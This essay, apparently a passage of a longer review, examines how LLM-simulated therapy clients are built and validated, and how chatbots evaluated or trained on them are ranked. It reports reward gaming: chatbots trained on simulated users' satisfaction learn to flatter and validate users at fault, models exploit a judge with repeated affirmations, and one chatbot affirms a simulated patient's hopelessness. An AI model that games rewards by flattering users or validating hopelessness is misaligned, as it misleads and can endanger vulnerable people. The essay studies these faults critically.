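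Expert checks are better, but the experts can share the designer's theory. *When Clients Stop Following* bases its client's reactions on cognitive behavioural therapy and had four experts in that therapy judge them. The simulator's predictions of emotional change matched human judgment 74–81% of the time, depending on the language model. This agreement suggests that the simulator applies the theory competently, but it is weak evidence about real clients for a therapist who rejects the theory. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about anyone who uses a psychological test.

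*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of the classic criteria to AI benchmarks. Convergent validity requires that measures of the same ability agree, and discriminant validity requires that the pattern of agreement separate that ability from others. For a hidden-state test, improvement in $h$ should track people's private reports of relief much more closely than it tracks a chatbot's politeness or the length of its replies. If it tracks warmth and relief equally well, the test can't distinguish soothing distress from resolving it.

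Many AI benchmarks lack this kind of support. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Of the papers reviewed, 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Nearly half of the papers' definitions were of contested concepts, and "resolution" is surely contested too. One designer may take it to mean that the man feels at peace, and another that his wife knows. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of such a concept separately. Here, that means scoring the feeling and the cause separately.

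### Checks a designer can run

Three checks need no human participants:

1. Build supporters with known habits. One only reassures, one only works on the cause, one does both, and one makes polite small talk. Run them all with the same clients, and include some clients, such as a recently bereaved woman who wants company, for whom comfort is the appropriate help. If the supporter that works on causes wins with her too, the rule probably rewards problem-solving whether or not the client needs it.
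2. Alter the update rule and report when the ranking changes. Suppose supporter C spends two replies on the cause and two on small talk that has no effect. C lowers $h$ by $2b$ and A lowers it by $4a$, so C wins only if a reply on the cause is worth more than two reassuring ones. A reader can then judge whether that is plausible. Zhu and colleagues published the exact algorithm that controls the client's stage in Evoke-Sim, so others could change its thresholds and run the test again.
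3. Swap the language model that plays the client, then separately the one that judges the conversation. A large change in the ranking is a warning that the result depends on the model. A stable ranking is only mildly reassuring, because the models may share the error.

These checks can expose a fragile result, but it takes a study with people to find out whether rule 1 or rule 2 is closer to the truth. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to a chatbot like A or one like B, then ask them privately about their distress right afterwards and again a week later. Rule 1 predicts that B's users will end up less distressed than A's, and rule 2 predicts the opposite. Before collecting the data, the designer should publish the prediction, including the size of the expected difference and what result would count as a failure.

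Some studies already check simulations against people in related ways. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tested how well simulated users reproduced human judgments of AI assistants in maths tutoring and document writing. Giving the simulators detailed user profiles raised the correlation with human judgments from 0.61 to 0.77. Mohammadi and colleagues compared two psychiatric interviewing systems, first on simulated patients and then on 101 people. Experts rated the more elaborate system higher overall, by 0.25 points out of 5 in simulation but by only 0.08 with people. The two systems scored about the same for the quality of their diagnostic questions in simulation, but the elaborate one scored slightly worse with people (3.53 against 3.68). Different people talked to each system, so these small differences are uncertain, but a designer relying on the simulation would have expected a larger advantage.

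A failed prediction wouldn't by itself show what went wrong. Cronbach and Meehl list three possibilities, which for the man's simulator would be that $h$ doesn't measure distress, that the theory about what relieves distress is wrong, or that the experiment was a poor test of the theory. Perhaps B's users felt worse after a week because they had just had a painful conversation at home, and would feel better after a month. A designer who changes the rule to fit this explanation needs to test the new rule on new people, because almost any rule can be adjusted to fit existing results.

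## Experiments that change the simulated client or train on it

Without human participants, researchers can still measure how much the choice of simulated client matters. They can test the same chatbots on two kinds of client, or train a chatbot on a client's hidden score and see what it learns to do.

### Cooperative and resistant clients

In *When Clients Stop Following*, Yihao Qin and colleagues at Lanzhou University object that simulated clients give in too easily. A client resists for a few turns and then adopts the counsellor's view, which makes any fluent counsellor look effective. Their simulator, CARS, ties resistance to the client's beliefs. Each client has a main cognitive conceptualization diagram from the Patient-Ψ collection, plus a second set of beliefs about counselling itself, on subjects such as agendas, homework and having one's thoughts questioned. After each message from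 the counsellor, the client model works through these steps:

1. It identifies the topic and looks for a belief about counselling that the topic would trigger.
2. If it finds none, the client cooperates, follows the counsellor's lead and gradually talks about the problem.
3. If it finds one, it checks whether the counsellor's approach confirms what the client feared. If so, the client becomes defensive. If not, the reply depends on the client's mood and preferred style of counsellor.
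4. It changes an emotion value between 0 and 100 and writes a reply of at most two sentences.

An invented belief for the man who has lost his job might be "if I agree to a plan, I'll fail at it and look useless". Supporter B would trigger it by suggesting that he choose an evening to tell his wife, and would confirm it by pressing him for a date. Supporter A would never trigger it, so the man would cooperate with A throughout.

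Qin and colleagues tested 19 counsellors, made up of four general-purpose models, eleven models built for counselling, and four versions of their own system, STREAMS. Each talked to cooperative clients modelled on Patient-Ψ's and to 30 resistant CARS clients. DeepSeek-V3.2 played all the clients and judged the conversations. Its scores for therapy technique included these:

| Counsellor | Cooperative clients | Resistant clients |
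|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.52 | 9.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 7.62 | 8.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.13 | 8.33 |
| STREAMS, with GPT-5.4 writing the replies | 9.75 | 8.94 |
| STREAMS, with its own model writing the replies | 9.28 | 7.87 |
| SoulChat2, a counselling model | 7.06 | 5.39 |

All four versions of STREAMS beat every general-purpose model when the simulated clients were cooperative, but GPT-5.4 came first when they were resistant. The experiment can't show which ranking is right, because that depends on how real clients behave. Each ranking could be right for some of them.

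Qin and colleagues think the general-purpose models' high scores were undeserved. Clients stayed cooperative with these models in more than 70% of turns, and the models used safe strategies, mainly explaining psychology and asking about the client's experience, instead of engaging with the resistance. The clients' mood scores were also better in the resistant condition, which the team attributes to less exposure to negative content.

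The mood scores are weak evidence for this. Eight of the eleven counselling models and all four versions of STREAMS also had better mood scores with resistant clients, although the counselling models provoked far more argument and denial. A simpler explanation is that CARS and Patient-Ψ are different simulators with different instructions, so the comparison changed more than the client's resistance.

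Other scores support the team's suspicion better. With resistant clients, GPT-5.4 ranked first of the 19 on seven of ten measures, including technique and the working relationship, but last on mood and depressive symptoms. Soothing without resolution might produce scores like these, because the client would like the counsellor but feel no better. But the same model played the clients and did the scoring, and GPT-5.4 came last on mood by only 0.01.

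The argument that general-purpose models avoid difficult subjects is also inconsistent. Clients openly resisted GPT-5.4 in 26% of turns and the self-contained version of STREAMS in 23%, yet Qin and colleagues call resistance low for GPT-5.4 and moderate for STREAMS. They treat questions about the client's experience as a safe choice when general-purpose models ask them, but as exploration when STREAMS does. Clients resisted MiniMax-M2.5, another general-purpose model, in 52% of turns, which does not suggest that it avoided difficult subjects.

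Their own measure of responsiveness also put GPT-5.4 first. It estimates how strongly each reply depends on what the client has just said, and gives a client turn $p_t$ the weight

$$w_t = -\log_2 P(p_t),$$

so a turn with a probability of 1/16 counts four times as much as one with a probability of 1/2. With resistant clients, GPT-5.4 scored 1.15 and the self-contained STREAMS 0.79. The team's explanation is that GPT-5.4 used its responsiveness to defuse resistance. That may be right, but the measure can't distinguish defusing resistance from working through it.

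In one published example, a client who works in a laboratory can't finish a piece of writing. GPT-5.4 answers a vague remark with an eloquent interpretation, and the client stays vague. STREAMS asks the client to rate numerically how badly the problem has affected their work. The client objects because numbers recall the laboratory's output targets. STREAMS then drops the rating and asks about the past week, and the client describes staring at an unfinished conclusion while a colleague published another paper. The clumsy question led to a useful disclosure, but one selected example isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

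STREAMS also has information that real counsellors lack. One module chooses a strategy and another writes the reply, and the first receives the client's emotion value from CARS. In training, the first module was rewarded for raising that value and for moving through the stages of a session. Moving forward earned 0.5 points, or 2.5 if the emotion value was above 70, so the module had an incentive to improve the client's mood first. STREAMS is therefore a poor guide to how a chatbot would handle masking, because it doesn't have to infer the client's feelings from their words.

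### What the experts checked

In 120 conversations, four therapy experts agreed with CARS about clients' emotional changes 74–81% of the time. They also rated the timing and strength of the clients' resistance between 3.61 and 4.16 out of 5, depending on which model played the client. Like the annotators who checked SAGE, the experts knew the client's profile and private reasoning, and they judged only the direction of each emotional change.

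The validation conversations also used only SoulChat2, Graph2Counsel (another counselling model) and STREAMS as counsellors, partly to make sure the clients expressed their resistant beliefs. The experts therefore didn't check the clients who cooperated with a general-purpose model, who mattered most to the argument.

In a separate evaluation, four licensed practitioners rated six of the counsellors and gave the highest marks to STREAMS with GPT-5.4 writing its replies. Of those six, STREAMS with GPT-5.4 also had the model judge's highest score for technique. Qin and colleagues say the practitioners' ratings contradict the judge's ranking, but the practitioners rated no general-purpose model on its own.

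CARS mostly varies visible resistance. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their count of resistant turns may miss a client who changes the subject while seeming to cooperate, and that their clients may not cover passive withdrawal. An experimenter would isolate masking by keeping the profile and update rule fixed and changing only how much of the hidden state shows in the client's words.

### Training on SAGE's emotion score

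RLVER, an early result from 2025, comes closer to that experiment. Wang and colleagues trained a chatbot by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The reward for a conversation was the client's final emotion score in SAGE, divided by 100:

$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}.$$

The chatbot was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, instructed to improve a friend's mood or become closer to them. Training used 500 invented situations. On SAGE's 100 test situations, the chatbot's average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models. The share of clients who reached the top score rose from 2% to 42%, and the share who finished below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. DeepSeek-V3 played the clients in both training and testing, and both sets of situations used the same eight hidden intentions, so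 the test closely resembled the training.

The version that scored 79.2 wrote out its reasoning before each reply. Without that step, the same training method reached 61.7. In everyday chat rather than emotional support, the reasoning version improved from 37.8 to only 62.1.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training with their more reserved version of SAGE's client. It never reveals its hidden intention, and it is also harder to please, since a supporter has to address its goal explicitly, while the ordinary client may respond well to general encouragement. In a comparison on sample replies, the emotion score rose after 52.4% of them with the ordinary client and 33.1% with the reserved one. The reasoning chatbots scored as follows:

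| Client used in training | Tested on ordinary clients | Tested on reserved clients |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Reserved | 66.4 | 44.7 |

The same trained chatbot scores about 20 points lower when the client is more reserved, so a score means little without a description of the client. The chatbot trained on ordinary clients still scores higher than the one trained on reserved clients in both tests, including the test with reserved clients.

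Wang and colleagues suggest that a strict, reserved client gives a chatbot too little feedback to learn what works. In support of this, the version without a reasoning step reached only 19.8 after training with reserved clients, barely above the untrained model. A client that hides its feelings well may therefore be more useful for testing chatbots than for training them. But the reserved client was both quieter and stricter, so the experiment can't show how much of the poor training results came from concealment.

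### Empathy or a reward for comfort

The team also tracked how the chatbot's behavior changed during training. Praise and what they call deep empathy became much more common. In the reasoning version, deep empathy rose from 0.8 to 6.5 on their frequency measure. Advice stayed below 1.1 in every version but became more effective. Early in training, the emotion score fell by about 4 points on average when the chatbot gave advice, but by the end it rose.

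Wang and colleagues conclude that the reward steered the chatbot away from shallow solutions and towards genuine empathy, and they have some evidence for this. Model judges rated the chatbot higher on five skills after training, including insight into the client's main concern, and longer replies alone don't explain its higher scores. Its advice also got better results, which suggests that it learned when to offer advice.

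A competing explanation is that SAGE rewards comfort and the chatbot learned to supply it. SAGE tells the client model that its goal is to satisfy its "emotional value" through talking, and has the background writer put the hidden intention ahead of seeking specific advice. The category of deep empathy is also broad enough to include agreeing with the client's view and telling a story about the supporter's own similar experience, which a chatbot would have to make up.

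The test scores fit the rival reading too. Besides the 49 test clients whose wishes a supporter could meet without addressing the problem, there were 51 who wanted advice, analysis or help to reflect on what had happened. Even if all 49 had finished on 100, an overall average of 79.2 would require the other 51 to average

$$\frac{100 \times 79.2 - 49 \times 100}{51} \approx 59.$$

These clients did fairly well with a chatbot that seldom gave advice or analysed problems. The chatbot may have given the right help at the few moments that mattered, or the clients may have accepted comfort instead, as Wang and colleagues say the ordinary client sometimes does. I think the second explanation is more likely, but the average score can't distinguish between them. A better test would report the scores and the strategies used separately for each hidden intention.

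*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (November 2026) describes training a chatbot for empathy on a mixed group of simulated users, some of whom secretly want validation. The trained chatbot could still tell users who were at fault from users who weren't, but it sided with both more readily. In an invented example, a chatbot that sided with 60% of blameless users and 20% of those at fault before training might side with 85% and 48% afterward. Statistically, its responses would separate the two groups about as well as before, but it would side with users at fault more than twice as often.

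This happens because every user rewards the chatbot for satisfaction, but the chatbot can't see which users want validation, so it learns an average policy and applies it to everyone. When the researchers set up the training differently, the chatbot learned to target particular users, as earlier work had found when susceptible users' traits were visible. A chatbot can therefore still game the reward when the client's goal is hidden, and hiding the goal can spread the flattery to people who never wanted it. If the man asked whether it was wrong to lie to his wife for weeks, a chatbot trained like this would be more likely to tell him he had done nothing wrong, whether or not he hoped to hear it.

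### Attempts to prevent gaming

Wang and colleagues call their reward "verifiable" because the simulator records its reasons for every change in the score, and they expected a wide variety of clients to make the reward harder to game. The recorded reasons help a person check for mistakes, but the reward can still be wrong, since the simulator can record a clear reason for raising the score after empty praise.

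Designers can also write limits into the simulator. In EIBench, Zhu and colleagues tell the client not to accept apologies or solutions too quickly, and warn that one nice line shouldn't greatly reduce anger. These limits weaken the effect of comforting replies, but the effect can still add up. If each generic reply lowers anger by 2 points, eight of them lower it by 16, which is two-fifths of the way from a starting level of 80 to a good ending at 40. The instructions also let the conversation stop once it has become empty pleasantries, but this helps only if the client model detects them.

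*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) studies a related task, in which a model learns to imitate human conversation and a model judge provides the reward. The trained models exploited the judge by writing overlong replies full of repeated affirmations and excessive politeness. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these tricks, but new ones appeared. The tricks worked less well on a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which the team hadn't used in training because of cost and rate limits.

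The obvious check on RLVER is to change the judge, and preferably to include people, because its published scores come from models, with DeepSeek-V3 playing the clients and labelling the chatbot's strategies. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) has a stronger design. Its researchers trained RLVER three times as a baseline for their own method, and used DeepSeek-V3 only for training and the SAGE test. To see whether the skills carried over, they used other tests, including EIBench with Qwen3-Max as the client, and ratings from people who didn't know which system they were rating. This kind of design can reveal whether a chatbot has only learned to score well with DeepSeek-V3.

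Blinded ratings still can't show whether relief lasts. RLVER's reward stops at the last message, so a chatbot isn't penalized if the man feels just as bad the next morning. A designer could delay the reward until a second session, as in the constructed script for relapse, but the chatbot would then learn the designer's rule for who relapses.

### Simulated patients between sessions

*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Ian Steenstra and colleagues, February 2026) follows simulated patients with alcohol use disorder through the weeks between sessions. Gemini 2.5 Pro plays each patient and keeps ten hidden ratings from 1 to 5, including hopelessness, craving and confidence in staying sober.

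After each message from the chatbot, the patient interprets the message in light of its beliefs, updates the ratings, and writes down why they changed. Before replying, it chooses a way to manage the emotion, such as changing the subject, venting or suppressing it. In the published example, hopelessness rises from 4 to 5 because the patient thinks the therapist has ignored its struggle. The patient wants to keep control, so it distances itself from the feeling and says "Easier said than done". The design can therefore represent masking, and it records when the patient decides to mask.

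Between sessions, a model writes a journal of the patient's week, updates the ratings, and decides whether any of a list of bad events has happened, including relapse, dropping out and suicide. It also records how much the patient blames the therapist.

Steenstra and colleagues built 15 patients, covering five types of alcohol problem at three stages of readiness to change. They compared four chatbots with an official education booklet on drinking and with a deliberately harmful chatbot. Two of the four had detailed instructions in motivational interviewing. Each condition had 30 courses of treatment, planned as four weekly sessions. Only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place, because treatment ended when a simulated patient dropped out or died by suicide. Leaving out the harmful chatbot, the totals were:

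| Condition | Adverse outcomes | Severe psychological crises | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no therapy instructions | 217 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini, motivational interviewing | 262 | 2 | 1 |
| Character.AI's "Psychologist" | 268 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT, motivational interviewing | 362 | 12 | 1 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

The harmful chatbot lost all its patients after one session, so the simulation can at least be used to identify terrible care. But the choice of measure matters. Its patients had fewer crises involving self-harm during sessions than the other chatbots' patients did, probably because they left before one could occur.

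The ranking of the other conditions also depends on the measure. Plain ChatGPT had the fewest adverse outcomes but three suicides, while ChatGPT with therapy instructions had many more adverse outcomes and one suicide. The differences in suicides were not statistically significant. The chatbots were the free or standard versions from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

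Some of the findings look like cases of soothing without resolution. Mental health professionals who explored the results noticed that simulated patients rated Character.AI highly although it had many adverse outcomes. One said that early in their own career, they too had clients who liked them but did poorly. In one conversation, a patient's private reasoning reads, "This feels validating, but confirms my hopelessness." A single score for how much the patient liked the reply would not have shown that it confirmed the patient's hopelessness.

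In the worst Character.AI conversations, the chatbot did more than soothe. It joined in a simulated patient's dark metaphors, debated how to escape from a flooded mine, and eventually agreed with the patient's description of themselves as a broken tool. The simulated patient died by suicide after that session. Steenstra and colleagues argue that the transcript is evidence of dangerous behavior regardless of how realistic the patient is, because a chatbot that does this with a simulated patient could do it with a person. I agree, and this is the study's strongest result because it doesn't depend on how the hidden ratings changed or on what the model generated about events after the session.

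The totals do depend on those things, and the booklet's result is a reason to doubt them. The patients who read the educational booklet had 489 adverse outcomes, about 16 each in at most four weeks. A booklet may well help less than conversation, but it is hard to believe that it does this much harm. These patients also had slightly different instructions, since they were reading rather than talking, and there was no untreated group to show how often the simulator produces bad weeks anyway. The totals also add up all the sessions, so if a chatbot keeps its patients longer, there are more weeks in which adverse outcomes can occur.

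Nine raters with experience or knowledge of treating substance use disorders reviewed a sample of the first sessions. On average, they rated the patients 3.77 out of 5 for realism, and 4.27 for whether the journals and adverse outcomes made clinical sense. These ratings support the individual stories more than the total numbers of adverse outcomes, because a relapse can make sense for every patient in a sample and still happen far too often. When Steenstra and colleagues showed their results to nine developers, clinicians, safety testers and policy experts, they most often asked for a comparison with human counsellors. If experienced counsellors treated the same simulated patients and the totals stayed high, the simulator would probably be the cause.

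## Comparisons of simulated clients with people

Several teams have compared what simulated clients write with what people write in similar conversations. They mostly found that simulated clients reveal too much and recover too soon. These findings are a reason to doubt that a language model can play someone who hides distress, but the comparisons didn't test that ability.

### Recovery within a few messages

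The most detailed comparison is *PSI-Bench*, which covers depression. It uses 1,398 human conversations: 923 support chats between crowd workers and 475 transcripts of counselling or motivational interviewing. The researchers say they used crowd-sourced and acted material because privacy and ethical rules make recordings of real therapy hard to get.

They took a client profile from each conversation and had a language model play that client for up to 16 turns, with another model as the counsellor. Seven models played the clients, each in two frameworks: Patient-Ψ, with its diagram of beliefs, and Roleplay-doh, which turns experts' comments on a simulated client into written principles and checks each reply against them.

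Another model sorted the clients' messages into stages. In the "problem" stage, a client describes distress without much insight. In "transition", the client starts to reflect, and in "change", the client reaches a new understanding or makes a plan. More than 40% of the human clients were in the problem stage throughout the 16 turns, while the simulated clients began leaving it quickly at about turn 3.

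The simulated clients' mood changed just as fast. Their early messages were mostly negative, but the share of positive messages was already rising by the fourth turn. Human clients were neutral 30–50% of the time at any given turn, and their positive messages increased only modestly before declining again. If the man who has lost his job behaved like the simulated clients, by his fourth message he might be explaining how shame keeps him silent and feeling hopeful about it.

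Simulated clients also wrote much longer messages than people did. Human messages averaged 18 words, while the simulated clients' averages ranged from 64 to 319, depending on the model and framework. More of the simulated clients' messages contained words linked to depression, but these words made up a smaller share of their text than of people's.

The simulated clients may have recovered quickly partly because of their counsellor. They talked to gpt-oss-20b, which may have steered them towards insight, while the human clients talked to people. The findings held when a model trained on therapists' preferences replaced gpt-oss-20b, but a human counsellor might still have kept the simulated clients in the problem stage for longer.

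Larger models did not reliably resemble people more closely. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss was closer to people than the 120-billion version in both frameworks, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the best score. The researchers suspect that larger models write too coherently and with too much self-awareness. They also conclude that the framework matters more than the model, but their scores don't clearly support this. Changing only the framework moves the overall score by about 8 points out of 100 on average, and so does changing only the model.

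Twenty mental health professionals then compared pairs of simulated conversations and chose the one that was more like a real patient's. Their majority choices matched the benchmark's ranking 92% of the time (kappa 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, the pairs were all at least four places apart in a ranking of 14, and the professionals saw only the first three client messages of each conversation, so they could judge length and polish but not recovery over 16 turns. A separate task supports the recovery finding better. In it, the professionals labelled individual messages, and their majority labels matched the model's 80% of the time for stage and 85% for mood.

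### Students, recorded sessions and experts' experience

Human role-players provide a closer match than archived conversations, since they can play the same cases as the model. Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*, analysed 64 German chats in which a student played the client and 74 in which Mixtral 8x7B did. A classifier labelled each sentence, and the clients' sentences differed most in these categories:

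| What the client's sentence does | Student clients | Simulated clients |
|---|---|---|
| Explores or clarifies the problem | 59% | 45% |
| Works on a solution | 11% | 18% |
| Closes the conversation | 6% | 12% |

The simulated clients also moved towards solutions in the second half of the conversation, while student clients tended to keep discussing the problem. Student counsellors did less to organise the chat when the client was a model, possibly because the model followed the expected order without help.

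Rudolph and colleagues attribute the pattern to the model's tendency to disclose whatever problems its instructions contain. That is plausible, but they counted types of sentence and didn't record when each fact came out. They also tested only one older model, and the two sets of chats came from different platforms and partly different students. The role-players were acting too, and a student who knows that a classmate needs practice may keep a problem going longer than a real client would.

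In *Can You Share Your Story?* (2025), Kim, Yoo and colleagues compare simulated clients with "real-world clients", but no real clients took part. Three counselling experts read 20 sessions in which GPT-4o-mini played both roles, and described how the client differed from the clients they knew. About 36% of their comments were about too much self-awareness, 26% about too much openness about experiences, 19% about too much openness to suggestions, and 11% about emotions that changed too fast. The experts said real clients often don't know what to answer because they are confused or have never thought about the question. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), experts also found a simulated client too agreeable and too grammatical.

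Not every comparison finds a clear difference in emotion. *Feel the Difference?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 76 videos labelled as cognitive behavioural therapy, collected from sites such as YouTube, with sessions written entirely by language models. It used a dictionary that scores words for qualities such as positivity. The paper's summary says real sessions vary more emotionally, but this is mainly true of the counsellors. The positivity of clients' words varied slightly more in the synthetic sessions, and the difference was statistically significant in only one of ten samples. This is consistent with *PSI-Bench*, because a client who moves steadily from despair to hope can show as much variation as one who goes back and forth.

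None of these four comparisons with human clients included anyone observed in confidential therapy. Their results agree fairly well that simulated clients are too articulate and cooperative, but they give only a rough idea of how much real clients differ.

### What trainees noticed

Trainees who practise on a simulated client can notice when it reacts oddly to something they have said. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026), 94 novice counsellors each talked to three clients played by GPT-4o. Experienced counsellors wrote the cases and the principles for playing them, such as resisting suggestions and being reluctant to open up. The clients seemed authentic to nearly everyone, with average ratings between 6.1 and 6.3 out of 7.

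One trainee, who had experience with substance use, said that the simulated client politely refused every suggestion, whereas most people would start lying after the third or fourth question. They would call the idea a good one and promise to try it "just to get you to shut up". PatientAct includes this behaviour, compliance without engagement, as a form of resistance. The simulated client followed its instruction to resist by refusing openly, which made it more honest than a person might be.

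A student in another study had the opposite complaint, that a simulated patient seemed machine-like when it lied unconvincingly about what it had done between sessions. In *Scaffolding Empathy*, Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore (2025) had 18 counsellors and students practise with SimPatient, an earlier simulator of alcohol misuse from Steenstra's group. Each participant met the same patient three times. Several other participants wanted more resistance, and one said that real patients relapse far more often.

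Of the trainees' remarks in the two studies, these come closest to describing a simulated client failing to hide its distress. But they are two people's impressions, and neither study set out to test whether clients could deceive a counsellor.

### Proposed causes

Mohta and colleagues list oversharing and too little variety as the two most common problems in simulating patients. The usual explanation for oversharing is that companies train language models to be agreeable and helpful. Steenstra and colleagues cite earlier research on this tendency and say it makes resistant or deceptive patients hard to simulate. Like a helpful assistant, most simulated clients answer questions in full, accept reasonable advice and thank the other person.

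These comparisons fit the explanation but don't test it, because all seven models in *PSI-Bench* had already been trained as assistants. Researchers could isolate the effect of that training by having one open model play the same clients, with the same counsellor, before and after it. ResistClient became less cooperative after training on edited counselling sessions, so further training can change the behaviour. Outside counselling, Li, Liu and Huang (2025), in *VicSim*, trained a small model on real chats in which people reported safety incidents, and human raters found it more human-like than GPT-4. Neither result shows what caused the original problem.

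Safety training is another possible cause. *PSI-Bench* cites earlier work suggesting that it limits how well models can imitate depressed speech. But the simulated clients' first messages were more negative than people's, whereas one might expect less distress from the start if safety training were the main cause. It might still make the clients more hopeful as the conversation continues, so it explains their quick recovery better than their opening messages.

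The evidence is stronger for a cause that designers control, which is how much information they give the client model. Sabour and colleagues blame profiles that make every fact equally available, and PatientAct's clients resisted less when the model had the whole profile. But withholding a secret can't prevent a cheerful recovery, because a model given no facts about the man's family can still write that he feels much better.

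In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, instructions alone did little to make a simulated client less open or self-aware. When prompted to behave like a realistic client, GPT-4o-mini scored 5.0 out of 5 for both openness and self-awareness. When prompted to show little of either, it still scored 4.28 for openness and 4.15 for self-awareness. GPT-4o-mini also did the scoring. It is a small model from 2024, so newer models may follow such instructions better.

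### Can a model mask distress?

Revealing too much, recovering too soon and failing to mask distress are different faults. A simulated client reveals too much when, for example, it mentions a lost job before the chatbot has earned its trust. A model that turns positive by the fourth message should have no trouble writing "thanks, I feel better", so that is probably the easy part of masking. It is harder to keep the client distressed while it says this, avoid accidental clues, and have the distress return later for a reason.

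A simulated client can appear to mask distress by accident. Patient-Ψ's profile never changes, so when its client cheers up after a few turns, the client expresses less distress while the recorded problem stays the same. The client isn't hiding anything; the model has drifted from its profile. An evaluator who counted this as masking would be mistaking a simulation error for hidden distress.

*The Average Patient* comes closest to a direct test because it compares models with people who were told to deceive. In an existing study, 39 uninjured students pretended to have been injured to get a tuition discount, and filled in a questionnaire about post-traumatic symptoms. They answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores. When 17 language models played a genuinely injured student, they gave that answer at most 37% as often. When told to fake the injury, 15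 of the 17 models raised both their total scores and their share of "extremely" answers, while the human fakers' total scores were no higher than those of the injured students.

The models imitated illness more crudely than even the students who were faking it. But the students were exaggerating symptoms, whereas clients who mask their distress hide them. A model that overdoes exaggeration may also overdo masking, for instance by gushing with gratitude, but we can't infer that from this experiment.

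In the same paper, researchers gave five models symptom profiles from real survey respondents, without an instruction to deceive, and interviewed the simulated patients. When a profile listed a symptom as occurring on "several days", human raters who read some of the transcripts rated it as more frequent 75% of the time. The patients therefore tended to sound worse than their profiles, which is the opposite of masking.

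Designers can tell a model to hide distress. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) includes a simulated depressed user instructed to play down symptoms and any mention of suicidal thoughts. This is a useful situation in which to test a chatbot, but the instruction is not evidence that the simulated user hides distress as a person would.

A direct test would need people whose hidden distress is known. Researchers could adapt the suppression experiments by asking 100 volunteers to chat with a supporter about a real worry and telling half of them to seem fine. The volunteers would privately rate their distress after each message. Language models would then play the same people, using their worries, ratings and instructions. Readers would see only the clients' messages and try to identify who was hiding distress.

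The results would give designers a target for the leak score. If, to use invented numbers, readers identified 60% of the human maskers and 90% of the simulated ones, with equally few false alarms, the simulated clients would be too easy to read. If readers identified only 20% of the simulated maskers, the test would be harder than real life, and a chatbot might fail it for missing distress that most readers also missed.

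No published study appears to compare simulated clients with people who hide distress. It is therefore unknown whether language models can mask distress as people do, although current evidence suggests that the models do it badly unless a program controls the information they receive.

### What realism ratings miss

People who rate a conversation for realism can notice stilted language, but they see only the client's words, not the rule that changes the client's hidden state. In the earlier example, the man could thank supporter A in the same words under either rule and get the same realism rating, even though B would rank above A under only one of them.

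In a study by Louie and colleagues, highly rated simulated clients resisted suggestions but responded no differently to empathetic and unsympathetic replies. Trainees who practised with them without feedback learned to make fewer inappropriate suggestions, but the share of their replies showing strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points. That share did not fall among trainees who also received automated feedback.

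Louie and colleagues think the trainees became less empathetic partly because empathy made no difference to the simulated client. The last client was also less forthcoming about emotions, which may explain some of the drop in empathy. If Louie and colleagues are right, the trainees learned to be less empathetic from clients that seemed authentic to nearly everyone, because those clients reacted wrongly to empathy. A chatbot trained on such clients could also learn to be less empathetic.

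Raters can also approve each client separately and miss a fault in the whole set. Two clinical psychologists gave the 12 simulated patients in *TalkDep* (2025) an average of 3.92 out of 5. When *The Average Patient* tested the same patient descriptions without the original dialogue system, answers from different patients varied 1.6 to 4.8 times less than those of real people with the same total scores. Li and colleagues report that SimAI's clients vary more than those of three other simulators, but this comparison doesn't show whether their variety matches that of real clients.

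Showing the hidden state to raters helps only a little. SimPatient's users could see four hidden ratings, such as the patient's confidence in resisting alcohol, and the reasons for each change. They rated the realism of the changes 7.9 out of 10, but they were judging whether the numbers and reasons made sense, and a well-written reason can make a wrong number look right.

### Symptoms weeks later

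The most useful evidence would be a study showing that chatbots with better simulator scores leave real users with fewer symptoms weeks later, but there appears to be none. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) notes that research on mental-health chatbots has long been split between tests of response quality and clinical studies of patients, with little to connect them. EmoHarbor's inferred states helped predict people's ratings of chatbots, but people gave those ratings right after the conversation.

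Some studies have tracked real users for several weeks. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, for their first four weeks and measured changes in their psychological functioning. Because this study covered only one chatbot, it can't show whether a simulator ranks chatbots correctly.

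The number of chatbots matters as much as the number of users. If a simulator ranked three chatbots at random, it would match their true order one time in six, so a match would be weak evidence that the simulator works. With five chatbots, the chance falls to 1 in 120. Each chatbot would also need enough users to distinguish its effect from the others'. This could take thousands of people, because trials have found no significant long-term benefit on average and the differences between chatbots may be small.

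Researchers could start more cheaply by running chatbots from finished trials on the same simulated clients and checking whether the chatbots with higher scores had produced larger benefits at follow-up. A weak relationship would be hard to interpret, because the trials enrolled different kinds of people and many of the chatbots are old. But if supporters like A scored well in simulation and their real users were no better a month later, designers would have a specific reason to change the update rule.
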